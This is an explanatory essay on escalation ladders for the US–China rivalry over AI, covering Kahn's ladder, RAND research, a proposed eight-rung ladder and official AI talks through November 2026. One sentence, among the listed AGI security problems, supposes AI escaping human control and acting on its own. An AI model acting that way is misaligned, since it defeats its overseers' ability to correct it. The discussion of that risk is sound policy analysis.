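# Escalation ladders in the US–China rivalry over AI: choosing the rungs, placing measures on them and judging where the rivalry stands

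## What an escalation ladder is

An escalation ladder is a list of possible moves between rivals, ordered from least to most severe. American strategists developed the idea during the Cold War to study how a dispute between two nuclear powers might grow into a war and where it might stop. Analysts can also build ladders for other rivalries, including the one between the United States and China over artificial intelligence (AI).

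One week in November 2026 illustrates the analyst's problem. On Monday the 16th the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring export licences for advanced chips shipped to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, citing a high risk that the chips would end up in China. On Tuesday Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for the Chinese foreign ministry, called this economic coercion and said that China would take "necessary measures", according to the state news agency Xinhua (*U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). President Donald Trump was due in Shenzhen within hours for a summit and a likely meeting with President Xi Jinping. The two governments had also agreed in September to discuss the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence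 dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

A single verdict on whether the rivalry got better or worse that week leaves out most of what happened. With a ladder, the analyst can record the talks and the chip rule as separate moves of different severity, then ask how far each is from the next move up. Placing the talks on the ladder still takes some care, since a government can want them for more than one reason. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that, according to former US officials, safety talks also give Washington a view of China's advances and vulnerabilities.

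### Why the two states contest AI

Building a modern AI model takes computing power, or compute, mostly from specialised chips. More compute lets a developer train larger models, try more ideas and serve more users. Few companies can supply the chips. Nvidia and some other US firms design the leading ones, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, and only ASML in the Netherlands sells the machines that print the finest circuits. Chips are also the obvious place for a government to apply pressure because customs officers can count and stop them, whereas a trained model is a file that a thief can copy over a network.

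A Chinese company that cannot import chips may rent the use of them in a data centre abroad, and the November rule covers this too. Data centres anywhere in the world will need a US licence to provide large volumes of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026).

At the end of 2026, US companies have the strongest models, and the best Chinese models are some months behind. Officials disagree about how much that lead is worth. Li (2026) argues in *US-China AI rivalry, part 1* that both governments have come to regard AI as strategic infrastructure that calls for state control.

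One camp reasons from recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. Suppose one country is first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches humans across a wide range of tasks, including AI research. Its research then produces better AI, which speeds up the research again, and a rival who started a few months behind falls further behind with every round. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, took this argument seriously enough to recommend in November 2024 a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first.

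The other camp doubts that a lead would compound. Ideas leak, staff change employers, experiments still take chips and time, and a country gains power from AI largely by using it across its economy, which being first does not guarantee. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, argued in August 2025 that the leading models were clustering at similar levels of performance and that their makers kept overtaking one another. His evidence concerned the models of that summer, whereas the first camp is predicting what will happen once AI does most of the research.

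Whether an advantage in AI grows faster than it erodes matters a good deal for escalation. A government that expects the winner to keep its lead permanently has a reason to take large risks just before the race is decided, while one that expects rivals to catch up can treat a chip rule as tough trade policy.

In AI research, "superintelligence" means AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. But Stan reports that Trump and Xi agreed in September to use "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so the term may not refer to anything that advanced in official documents from late 2026.

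### Kahn's 44 rungs

Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, devised the best-known ladder. He was reacting to massive retaliation, a policy Secretary of State John Foster Dulles had announced in 1954, under which the United States might answer even a local, conventional attack with any weapon it had. This threat was hard to believe once the Soviet Union could strike back, because carrying it out would have been suicidal. *Rethinking the unthinkable* (Hanska, 2020) describes Kahn as looking for options between all-out war and surrender. Kahn published a draft ladder with 16 rungs in 1962 and the full version, with 44, in *On Escalation* (1965).

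The 44 rungs fall into seven groups, with a named threshold between each group and the next. In the table, "central" refers to the homelands of the two superpowers, and "counterforce" refers to attacks on weapons and armed forces rather than cities. The names follow Hanska's transcription from the book.

| Group | Rungs | Two of its rungs | Threshold above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subcrisis manoeuvring | 1–3 | Political, economic and diplomatic gestures (2); solemn and formal declarations (3) | Don't rock the boat |
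| Traditional crisis | 4–9 | Show of force (5); harassing acts of violence (8) | Nuclear war is unthinkable |
| Intense crisis | 10–20 | Large conventional war (12); nuclear "ultimatums" (16) | No nuclear use |
| Bizarre crises | 21–25 | Exemplary local nuclear war (21); declaration of limited nuclear war (22) | Central sanctuary |
| Exemplary central attacks | 26–31 | Exemplary attack on military (27); reciprocal reprisals (31) | Central war |
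| Military central wars | 32–38 | Slow-motion counterforce war (34); unmodified counterforce attack (38) | City targeting |
| Civilian central wars | 39–44 | Slow-motion countercity war (39); spasm or insensate war (44) | None |

Some of the placings look odd at first. "Barely nuclear war" is rung 15, five rungs below the line marked "no nuclear use", and Lawrence Freedman, a historian of nuclear strategy, told Prospect magazine that the first use of nuclear weapons on the ladder comes at rung 15. Kahn drew the line higher because he based it on how the other side would interpret nuclear use. At rung 15 a weapon goes off by accident or without authority, or someone makes it look that way, and he thought the other side might accept it as an isolated episode. Rung 21 is the first use that is unmistakably deliberate.

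Economic measures appear at both ends of the lower part of Kahn's ladder. Rung 2 includes legal but unfriendly acts. Rung 20, a "peaceful" worldwide embargo or blockade, is eight rungs above a large conventional war. Kahn placed it there because he judged pressure that continues day after day to be more escalatory than the acts below it, according to a passage reproduced in Baloogan Campaign wiki's *Kahn's Escalation Ladder*. The type of measure therefore does not determine its rung, since a trade restriction can be a gesture or close to the last step before nuclear war.

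Kahn saw the ladder as a convenient list of the strategist's options and did not expect a crisis to climb it in order. There were many paths through it, none of them "necessarily or inexorably to be followed", in a passage collected by Wohlstetter (2010), in *Herman Kahn*. He thought a department-store lift was an equally good image, with seven floors that each offer a range of goods suited to that floor. The number of rungs can also vary. Kahn used 44, while the French general André Beaufre, writing in the same year, used eight. According to *War's Logic* (2021), a study of American strategic thought, the underlying claim is that escalation is a form of bargaining with steps along the way, which Kahn argued largely in vain.

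### The vocabulary of escalation

A rung is a group of measures of similar severity that forms one step on a ladder. Kahn's fifth rung, the show of force, includes any act that hints that violence is possible. A threshold is a line between rungs that both sides recognise. Crossing it changes the responses they expect, as when an army crosses an international border.

A firebreak is a threshold strong enough to keep a conflict from spreading from one kind of action to a worse one. The standard example is the line between conventional and nuclear weapons, which the US defence official Alain Enthoven called a distinction "that both combatants can recognize and agree upon if they want to". Kahn thought no other line in war was so clear, but he expected that after two or three uses of nuclear weapons it would no longer be a strong barrier to further use in intense or vital disputes.

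Lines that clear are rare. *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a study for the US Air Force by Forrest Morgan, Karl Mueller, Evan Medeiros and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a line which at least one participant considers significant. The line exists in people's minds, so the other side may not know about it. Sometimes even the government concerned doesn't know where its line is, because it has never had to decide. The study gives the example of an attack on American satellites, where US leaders themselves could not say in advance how they would respond. Much of what states might do to each other's AI projects is at least as untried.

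Vertical escalation makes actions more severe, as when a state starts using a type of weapon it had held back. Horizontal escalation spreads the conflict to new places, parties or fields, as when Iraq fired missiles at Israel during the 1991 Gulf War. The November chip rule is mostly horizontal, since it extends a licence requirement to five more countries. Its clause on rented computing power is harder to classify, because it reaches data centres worldwide and also restricts a service, whereas the older concern was with goods. RAND's researchers found such mixed cases common and thought it was usually more useful to ask how and why an escalation happened than to label it vertical or horizontal.

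On the "how", they distinguish deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation.

Deliberate escalation means intentionally crossing a threshold in the hope of gaining an advantage. Germany did this in the First World War when it began unrestricted submarine warfare to strangle the British economy.

Inadvertent escalation happens when one side takes an action that it does not expect the other to see as escalatory. In 1995, NATO planners used cruise missiles against an air-defence target in western Bosnia only because the missiles suited the task, but Serb leaders saw the use of a new weapon as a major escalation. The advance of United Nations forces into North Korea in 1950 had far worse consequences, because it brought China into the war.

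Accidental escalation starts with an act that nobody intended. For example, German bombers struck London by mistake on 24 August 1940. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the following night, and that raid contributed to the German decision to bomb British cities for months.

The distinction between deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation matters because the remedies differ. A state deters deliberate escalation with threats, or by making sure that the move would fail. Threats do not prevent inadvertent escalation, because the other side does not know it is crossing a line. The remedy is to explain where one's lines are. Preventing accidents requires training, reliable equipment and clear orders. These remedies can conflict, since forces held on alert to deter an attack have more opportunities for accidents. *Wars Are Not Accidents*, an essay from the MIT Center for International Studies,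 cautions that incidents can escalate a crisis, but few wars have begun without policymakers authorising them. Korea fits that pattern, since the United Nations side crossed a line unknowingly and the Chinese leadership then decided to intervene.

Escalation dominance is the ability to raise a conflict to a level where the other side does worse, so that it prefers to stop. NATO came close to it in the 1999 air campaign against Serbia, whose repeated countermoves failed to weaken the alliance's resolve. RAND's researchers are sceptical of it as a goal because attempts to impose it on a committed opponent more often produced counter-escalation. When one side did achieve it, this was usually because the opponent had a particular weakness, not because that side was stronger overall.

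### Three uses of a ladder

People use ladders to signal, to plan and to describe, and each job makes different demands on the list.

Signalling means showing the other side what would follow each action. It works only if both sides rank the rungs in roughly the same order. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the US government signalled by threatening Saddam Hussein with consequences if he used chemical weapons. The bombing of North Vietnam from 1965 to 1967 is the standard example of failed signalling. American planners moved the targets gradually closer to Hanoi so that its leaders would expect worse and give in. The message was less clear than the planners intended, and RAND's researchers doubt that a clear one would have changed much, given how committed the North Vietnamese were. Guo's phrase "necessary measures" is a weak signal because it specifies neither the act that would trigger a response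 nor the response.

A ladder used for planning depends less on the opponent, because it is a private checklist, which is how Kahn described his own. Its main benefit may be to expose gaps in a side's options before a crisis. If a rival can act at a rung where one's own side has no comparable option, leaders must either leave the move unanswered or respond disproportionately, which RAND calls an escalation dilemma.

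To describe the present state, an analyst places events that have already happened on the rungs. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Managing Crises in the Information Age* did this for the war in Ukraine in late 2022. It put the massing of Russian troops at rungs 5 and 6, the invasion at 12 and the annexation of Donetsk and Luhansk at 14, with talk of nuclear use pointing towards 15 and 16. Events fitted the ladder well, but not perfectly. Ukraine broke off diplomatic relations (rung 10) only on the day of the invasion (rung 12), and some rungs never occurred. A placement like this is therefore a judgement about severity and a poor guide to what comes next. RAND's researchers have deeper objections to the ladder as an image.

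Kahn's own ladder is poorly suited to describing the week of the chip rule. The rule would go at rung 2, among the unfriendly but legal acts, or, on the Chinese view, at rung 7, "legal" harassment. Either way, it falls below the second of six thresholds, and most of the some 35 rungs above it concern nuclear war. The dialogue on AI has no place on the ladder, which starts from disagreement and goes up. A ladder for this rivalry needs finer distinctions among the acts that Kahn passed over quickly. It also needs cooperative rungs at the bottom, so the eight-rung ladder in the next section begins with joint safety research.

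## Choosing the rungs for a rivalry over AI

An analyst building an escalation ladder for the AI rivalry first names the actors, then decides what "severe" means, sorts the possible measures into groups, marks the thresholds between groups, and finally tests whether informed people in both countries would rank the measures alike. Disagreements over a finished ladder often begin in the first two steps, with whose acts count or what makes one act worse than another.

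### Whose acts count

The players on Kahn's ladder were governments, which owned the weapons. Private companies build most AI, however, and *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025) describes this difference as one of the challenges for US policy.

An analyst who counts companies and universities as well as governments will find much more joint research to place at the cooperative end of the ladder. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) describes a good deal of cooperation between US and Chinese academics, some between companies and limited cooperation between the governments.

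Companies can also change the effect of a government's measure. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, restricted the chips used to train leading models. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) recounts that Nvidia then sold China the H800, a chip that complied with the rules, and that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used it for its V3 and R1 models. This weakened the control in practice, although neither government had taken a new step.

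Yet if the ladder counted every company's acts, it would no longer track relations between states. A Chinese firm that copies an American model may be acting for itself. The eight-rung ladder therefore counts only the acts of the two governments and of firms and researchers whom a government directs, funds or knowingly shelters. When it is unclear whether a government was behind an act, the analyst should record the act and mark its sponsor as unknown.

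### What severity means

How hostile an act is and whether it makes a crisis worse are separate questions. Douglass, Gartzke and colleagues (2024) separate them in *What is Escalation?* by giving each kind of act two weights. One measures how strongly the act indicates that a crisis is under way, and the other measures how much doing it today raises the chance that the crisis continues tomorrow.

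Scholars have firm views about which actions are more hostile, but they disagree about the effects of those actions. In the spiral model, threats provoke counter-threats, whereas in the deterrence model they persuade the other side to back down. Douglass's team studied 475 crises from the past century and estimated whether each kind of action tended to shorten or lengthen the rest of the crisis. The results fitted neither model in its classic form. The team also concluded that the labels "escalatory" and "de-escalatory" in its own dataset had been "perhaps premature", since they described only how an act looks.

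A ladder ranks acts by hostility, which could be measured by damage, reversibility, openness, legality or the number of people affected. These measures can rank the same two acts in opposite orders. Suppose that Chinese intelligence steals the weights of a leading American model (the numbers that make up the trained system) and that Washington bans all sales of advanced chips to China.

| Measure of severity | Theft of one leading model | Ban on all advanced chip sales | Which ranks higher |
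|---|---|---|---|
| Damage | The developer keeps its copy but loses some of its lead | A whole industry has less compute for as long as the ban lasts | Ban |
| Reversibility | Nobody can recall a copied file | Washington can lift the ban, though lost time stays lost | Theft |
| Openness | Secret, so the victim may not know or may stay quiet | Public, so Beijing is under pressure to answer | Ban |
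| Legality | A crime in the victim's country | Lawful in the United States, though Beijing objects | Theft |
| People affected | One company, its staff and its investors | Every Chinese AI developer and many of their customers | Ban |

Several of these entries are debatable. For example, theft would do more damage than the ban if a lead in AI compounds, because a single stolen model could then decide the contest.

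Recent practice supports the entry on reversibility. The US government has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) takes this as a sign that the government has not consistently behaved as though it were in a race.

Openness is the hardest of the five to use, because secrecy can make escalation either less or more likely. A secret act allows the victim to let the matter drop. But if the victim finds out, the secrecy is a reason to suspect that more is hidden.

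Most of these measures play little part in RAND's assessment of escalation risk. *Understanding Escalation* (Mazarr, Massicot and colleagues, 2025) lists 15 questions to ask about a proposed US action, including whether the rival is already in a crisis, whether the action would kill its people, and whether it threatens the rival's leaders or nuclear forces. Legality, reversibility and openness are not on the list. Many of the questions concern the situation rather than the act, which is one reason the researchers hold that the risk cannot be reduced to a single number. A chip ban belongs on the same rung whether it comes in a quiet year or during a confrontation over Taiwan, but it is far more dangerous during the confrontation.

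The eight-rung ladder uses a sixth measure, intrusion, which is how far an act reaches into the other country against its will. Refusing to sell something intrudes less than breaking in to copy something, so theft ranks above the chip ban. Breaking in to cause damage intrudes more, and physical force more still. The ladder uses openness only to separate covert sabotage from overt cyberattack.

Intrusion is a useful criterion because an analyst can usually judge it without estimating damage, which governments conceal and which depends on forecasts about AI. But it ignores size, so a minor break-in at a university laboratory ranks above a ban that halves a country's supply of computing power. That ranking would be absurd if the rung were meant to describe a measure fully. Any placement should therefore come with a note on scale.

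### Grouping measures and marking thresholds

Sorting measures into broad groups is easier to defend than ranking them all in strict order. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), which tests how language models decide in nuclear scenarios, has five categories of action, from no escalation to the use of nuclear force. It ranks only three tiers, in rising order: no escalation, conventional threats or force, and nuclear threats or force. It assumes no order within a tier, and an AI ladder likewise does not need to rank the measures on a single rung.

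Rung numbers do not show how far apart the rungs are. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) scores non-violent escalation at 12, violent escalation at 28 and nuclear escalation at 60. The second gap is twice the first because the researchers judged the step to nuclear weapons to be much larger than the step to violence. They also ran their results with evenly spaced scores and with a "firebreak" version. All three scorings rest on judgements about distance, and without such a judgement it makes no sense to average rung 2 and rung 4 and report that the rivalry stands at 3.

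Some of the seven lines between the eight rungs would make better thresholds than others. The line below physical attack is the best candidate for a firebreak, since both governments can see a missile strike and recognize it as a physical attack. The line below export controls is also visible, because a government has to publish its rules for companies to follow them. The line between espionage and sabotage is much weaker. An intruder who can copy a model can often alter it too, so a victim who finds the intruder cannot be sure which is happening.

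### Would both sides agree on the order?

Signalling with a ladder requires both sides to order the rungs the same way and, Mazarr's team adds, to agree on which rung they occupy. The US and China may not meet these conditions, because Chinese military writers have their own framework, "effective control", which Xi used in his report to the Communist Party congress in 2017. Its four parts are to shape the situation, control crisis, curb war and win war. These are stages of a confrontation, and the same diplomatic or economic tool can be used in more than one of them. A Chinese strategist might therefore rank a chip ban against a computer intrusion differently depending on the stage.

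According to The Diplomat (2025), both governments have trouble reading each other's signals and sometimes miss them. It cites the 2022 trip to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, as an example of a dangerous moment. Beijing took the trip as a serious provocation, yet a list of escalatory measures could easily omit a visit by a legislator.

The test is simple to design. Researchers give a panel in each country the same measures in random order, ask each panel to rank them, and compare the two rankings pair by pair. Sixteen measures make 120 pairs. Subtracting the number of pairs the panels order differently from the number they order alike, then dividing the result by 120, gives Kendall's tau, a standard statistic that is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones.

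A high score can hide an important disagreement. Suppose each of the eight rungs has two measures, and two panels agree on everything except a licence rule for chips. The American panel places the rule on rung 4, while the Chinese panel places it above the six measures on rungs 5 to 7, just below physical attack. This produces only six reversed pairs and a tau of 0.9, although the panels disagree about one of the measures that the US government uses most. The analyst should therefore look at the reversed pairs before the score. Nobody has yet run this test on the eight-rung ladder, so its order remains a hypothesis about what the two sides would accept.

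### Three published models

Existing models differ in where they begin, where they end and what they put in order.

Friedrich Glasl, an Austrian conflict researcher, proposed nine stages of escalation in the early 1980s: tension, debate, actions instead of words, coalitions, loss of face, threats, limited destruction, total annihilation and "together into the abyss". In the first three stages both parties can still win, in the middle three one wins at the other's expense, and in the last three both lose. Glasl meant the model to cover divorces and office quarrels as well as wars, and he pictured escalation as a descent into more primitive ways of fighting.

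In Glasl's model, the parties' attitude to each other is largely what worsens from stage to stage. The model is therefore useful for identifying a change of aim, such as the point at which hurting the rival matters more than gaining anything. It is less useful for placing a particular measure. The November 2026 chip rule could belong to the stage of actions instead of words or, on Beijing's reading, to the stage of threat strategies. Talks also break off at Glasl's third stage, but in November a summit and a new chip rule came in the same week. That week is a small example of why critics call the model too deterministic.

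The US military's competition continuum has only three categories: cooperation, competition below armed conflict, and armed conflict. *Competition Continuum* (2019), a short doctrine note from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, introduced it to replace the simple division between peace and war. The note was not binding, but the idea entered the main US manual on joint operations in June 2022, according to The Lightning Press' *Conflict Continuum*.

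The categories apply to one issue at a time. In the note's example, the United States might compete with China over navigation in disputed waters and cooperate with it against piracy. An analyst of AI can also apply the categories issue by issue, but the middle one is too wide to use. It covers economic measures, intelligence work, political subversion and operations in cyberspace, so it includes both the chip ban and the stolen model without ranking them. It also includes rungs 3 to 6 of the eight-rung ladder, and would include many of the cyberattacks on rung 7.

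In August 2025, RAND researchers Michael Chase and William Marcellino sorted problems instead of acts, asking what incentives for conflict, competition and cooperation each of Mitre's five security problems would create between the two countries. The first four problems are that AGI might produce a decisive "wonder weapon", such as a tool for a crippling first cyber strike; shift the balance of power more gradually; teach non-experts to make dangerous weapons; or escape human control and act on its own. The fifth is that the race for AGI might itself cause instability.

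The incentives differ because a terrorist with an AI tutor threatens both Beijing and Washington, while a wonder weapon threatens whichever of them lacks it. Chase and Marcellino expect some cooperation to benefit both countries, but they think it will take "a deliberate and carefully calibrated diplomatic effort". Their approach explains why a government might want to move up or down the ladder, but not how serious a given move is.

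### The eight-rung ladder

The eight-rung ladder below is a synthesis that no government or research institute has adopted. The order of its upper half largely follows the account in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) of how states might disable a rival's AI project, from espionage through covert sabotage to attacks on data centres and wider hostilities. The lower half adds the cooperative and economic measures that account leaves out. The examples show the kind of act that belongs on each rung, whether or not it has happened.

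| Rung | Two example measures | What the act does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Joint safety research | State-funded institutes in both countries test a model together; the two sides share a method for detecting dangerous behaviour | Shares knowledge |
| 2. Official talks and incident channels | A regular government dialogue on AI; an agreed line for reporting AI accidents | Exchanges views and warnings |
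| 3. Open competition | Subsidies for domestic AI companies; a drive to win foreign users for domestic models | Strengthens one's own side |
| 4. Export controls and countermeasures | A licence requirement for advanced chips; limits on mineral exports in reply | Withholds something from the rival |
| 5. Espionage and model theft | Copying a model's weights from a company's servers; recruiting an insider to pass on chip designs | Enters and takes |
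| 6. Covert sabotage | Tampering with training data; secretly degrading a training run | Enters and damages, in secret |
| 7. Overt cyberattack | Openly disabling a data centre's network; shutting off its power through the grid's computers | Damages openly by computer |
| 8. Physical attack and war | A missile strike on a data centre; an armed blockade of a chip-producing territory | Uses or threatens armed force |

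The placement of espionage on rung 5 is the most doubtful. States spy on rivals, and often on friends, even when relations are good or negotiations are under way. If any act of spying put the rivalry on rung 5, the rivalry would never be lower, and the rung would carry no information. A workable rule is to treat routine spying as background and to record rung 5 when thieves take a leading model, the scale of spying jumps, or one government publicly accuses the other and acts on the accusation.

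Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, is also hard to place on one rung. A single company that does it through a paid account may have violated the terms of service, but it hasn't broken into anything, so its conduct arguably belongs with open competition. A state-backed campaign that uses thousands of false accounts looks much more like theft.

Embargoes and blockades differ in kind, although Kahn's rung 20 combined them. Douglass's team lists a blockade among armed acts and an end to economic cooperation among unarmed ones. The eight-rung ladder makes the same division, placing blockades, which navies enforce, on rung 8 and embargoes, which customs officers enforce, on rung 4. Ranking them by damage would sometimes reverse that order, because a total embargo can hurt more than a brief blockade.

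The order of rungs 6 and 7 can also be disputed, since secretly ruining a year of training could do far more damage than openly disabling a network for an afternoon. Overt attack ranks higher here because the victim's government cannot easily pretend that nothing happened. At the bottom of the ladder, joint research ranks as more cooperative than talks because it requires each side to share technical knowledge. This order holds only for research with official backing, because two professors can write a paper with much less political commitment than two governments need to set up an incident channel.

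### One ladder or several

The two countries can talk about safety, restrict chips and spy on each other in the same month. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) expects rivalry and the need for coordination to remain in tension, and advises US policymakers to manage that tension without choosing one over the other. It recommends both diplomatic channels with China on AI and keeping US technology from aiding China's AI development, which places its advice on rungs 2 and 4 at once.

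This is the main argument for separate ladders for safety, chips, cyber operations and military affairs. Each ladder would rank only measures of the same kind, and specialists on the two sides would be more likely to agree on the order. A chip ladder could also separate measures that rung 4 groups together, such as a licence requirement and an outright ban.

But governments respond across fields. A state might answer a cyberattack with sanctions, or a chip ban with a cyber intrusion. Four separate ladders would show the provocation and the response as unrelated events, and would give no way to judge whether the response was more severe, which is often what the other side most wants to know.

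A reasonable compromise is to keep one scale and record a separate position on it for each field. The Joint Chiefs of Staff similarly treat their three conditions as states of a relationship that can exist at the same time. The week of the November chip rule would then be recorded as rung 2 for safety and rung 4 for chips, without averaging the two.

The eight-rung ladder has no place for lesser military moves, such as a naval exercise near Taiwan or a rise in alert levels, because its middle rungs deal with technology and its top rung begins with a blockade or an attack. Widening rung 8 to include every show of force would ruin its value as a firebreak. An analyst does better to place military moves on a second ladder and read the two together, since a crisis over Taiwan could change the meaning of a chip rule overnight.

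## The cooperative rungs: joint safety research, official talks and incident channels

The measures on rungs 1 and 2 range from a jointly written paper to inspectors inside a data centre. Diplomats call many of them confidence-building measures, steps that give each side better evidence of what the other is doing. To judge a measure's value, an analyst needs to know what it obliges each government to reveal and how easily either could withdraw.

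| Measure | What each side reveals | How a side withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Co-authored research | Methods and results, most of which the authors publish anyway | Funders stop supporting new projects, though nobody can recall published work |
| Unofficial expert dialogue | The participants' opinions, which bind no government | Experts stop attending, often without an announcement |
| Official dialogue | What the government worries about, and perhaps how it tests models | It postpones the next round, and the other side notices |
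| Incident channel | That one of its own systems has gone wrong, soon after it happens | It leaves a call unanswered, perhaps in the middle of a crisis |
| Agreed limit | What it promises not to do | It renounces the promise or secretly breaks it |
| Verification | Evidence that it is keeping a promise, such as records of compute use | It refuses access, and the other side sees this at once |

Measures that require governments to reveal little are easy to start and easy to drop. Official talks are especially vulnerable to disputes over other subjects. After Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, for example, Beijing cancelled several rounds of military talks and suspended talks on climate change. Verification is much harder to negotiate, but it is valuable in large part because a government cannot quietly withdraw from it.

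Agreed limits are hard to place on a single rung. A promise alone belongs on rung 2, with the talks that produced it. The limit moves to rung 1 once the two sides exchange technical evidence that they are keeping the promise, because they are then sharing knowledge.

### Which safety research rivals can share

American and Chinese researchers work together more than researchers from any other pair of countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors on American papers and has stayed ahead since, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, by Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues. But most American papers on AI safety have no foreign co-author. The team's chart leaves out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so it cannot show whether joint work declined after the US chip controls of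 October 2022.

Few of these papers are enough to place the rivalry on rung 1, which requires official backing. Bucknall's team distinguishes coordination, where parties pursue the same goal in parallel, from collaboration, where they work on it together. The statement that ministers from 27 countries signed in Seoul in 2024 was coordination. The US and British AI safety institutes collaborated when they jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release. The US and Chinese governments have come closest to collaborating through the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. Both were among the 30 countries that supported this review of existing research in May 2024.

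The team then asked which areas of technical safety research would be least dangerous to share with a rival. It took four areas that governments or experts had already proposed for cooperation and assessed whether work in each could advance dangerous AI capabilities in general, help the rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give the rival an opening for sabotage.

| Area | More capable AI in general | Help for the rival | Other secrets | Opening for sabotage |
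|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Unlikely, though some methods uncover unknown properties of a model | Small if the sides check only claims that both already know | Inspectors could learn about chips and site security | A hidden flaw could let one side fake compliance |
| Protocols and best practices | Little, since they write down existing knowledge | Minimal | Avoidable by leaving out sensitive topics | No access to systems, though states can bend standards in their own favour |
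| Shared infrastructure | Possible, since general tools have many uses | Some, though partners can watch how a shared system is used | Possible if it builds on national infrastructure | Misuse of shared compute, or tampering with software |
| Evaluations of models | Mostly indirect, as developers chase test scores | Techniques for getting the best out of a model also improve it | Serious for tests of cyber or weapons skills | Joint tests may require privileged access to models |

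Bucknall and colleagues judged it easier to cooperate on research into verification methods and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations. They did not rank the two areas within each pair.

The difference between verification and evaluation explains much of the result. An evaluator tries to discover something, such as what data a model learned from, while a verifier checks a specific claim, such as that the model learned from a particular dataset. Rivals can therefore agree in advance on what verification will reveal. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, let members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of a set resolution.

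Evaluations are riskier to share because testing a model takes some of the same skills as improving it. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" raised its scores on many tasks, and some developers then built the instruction into their products. A government that shared a similar discovery to make tests more accurate would also reveal a way to improve a model's performance. Tests for false or biased content carry much less of this risk.

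The United States has shared safety technology with an enemy before. In the early 1960s it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authority. Early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Some AI safety techniques might likewise be shared without advancing a rival's capabilities, but a technique that also makes a model more useful could not be.

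The ranking covers only the risks of cooperation, which is an important limit. The team left the benefits for later work. Protocols may look safe partly because they can be vague, and a vague protocol does little to prevent an accident. The result for verification is about research into methods, such as helping to write the software that inspectors would use. Letting a rival's inspectors into a working data centre is a much bigger step.

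### Official contact from 2024 to 2026

AI first appeared on the agenda of a US–China summit in 2023, when President Joe Biden met Xi. Officials from both governments met in Geneva in May 2024 for talks dedicated to AI and planned further rounds.

Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024 and, according to both governments' published summaries, affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bucknall's team says the agreement also included a promise to avoid integrating AI into nuclear command and control systems, which goes further than the summaries. The difference matters because a military could leave the decision to a person and still use AI in the early-warning system that person relies on to know whether missiles are coming. The agreement included no means of checking compliance.

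Chow reports that Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to launch a new round of talks on AI safety. This reported intention is weaker evidence than the wording both governments published four months later.

In September 2026, China and the United States held what China's commerce ministry called their first dialogue on AI under the economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). They had already met on AI in Geneva two years earlier, outside that mechanism. Because the same consultations manage the 2025 trade truce, a tariff dispute could interrupt the AI talks.

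Xi then made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September, and each government issued its own list of results. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026) quotes the passage on the AI dialogue and the incident channel from each list, and the two are nearly identical. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", whereas the Chinese text has "in November 2026".

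Only the American account reports an agreement to call the technology "super intelligence". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) attributes that account to the White House, while the Chinese list, which Xinhua published as *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses "AI" throughout.

Matching texts are good evidence that both governments accept a commitment, but they are weaker than a single signed document because each side can later rely on its own version. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Xinhua's list records a separate military commitment to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", so the memorandum did not yet exist in September.

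On 10 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington expected the two sides to use the talks to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command (ChinaTechNews.com staff, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). China's public summary did not list these topics (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026), so they were an American agenda at that point. The exchange on testing would touch the area that Bucknall's team considered harder.

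Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the following week, around a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. On the 19th, Trump publicly opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to address AI's security risks and keep it under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

A day later Bessent told CNBC the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither government has explained how this would work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

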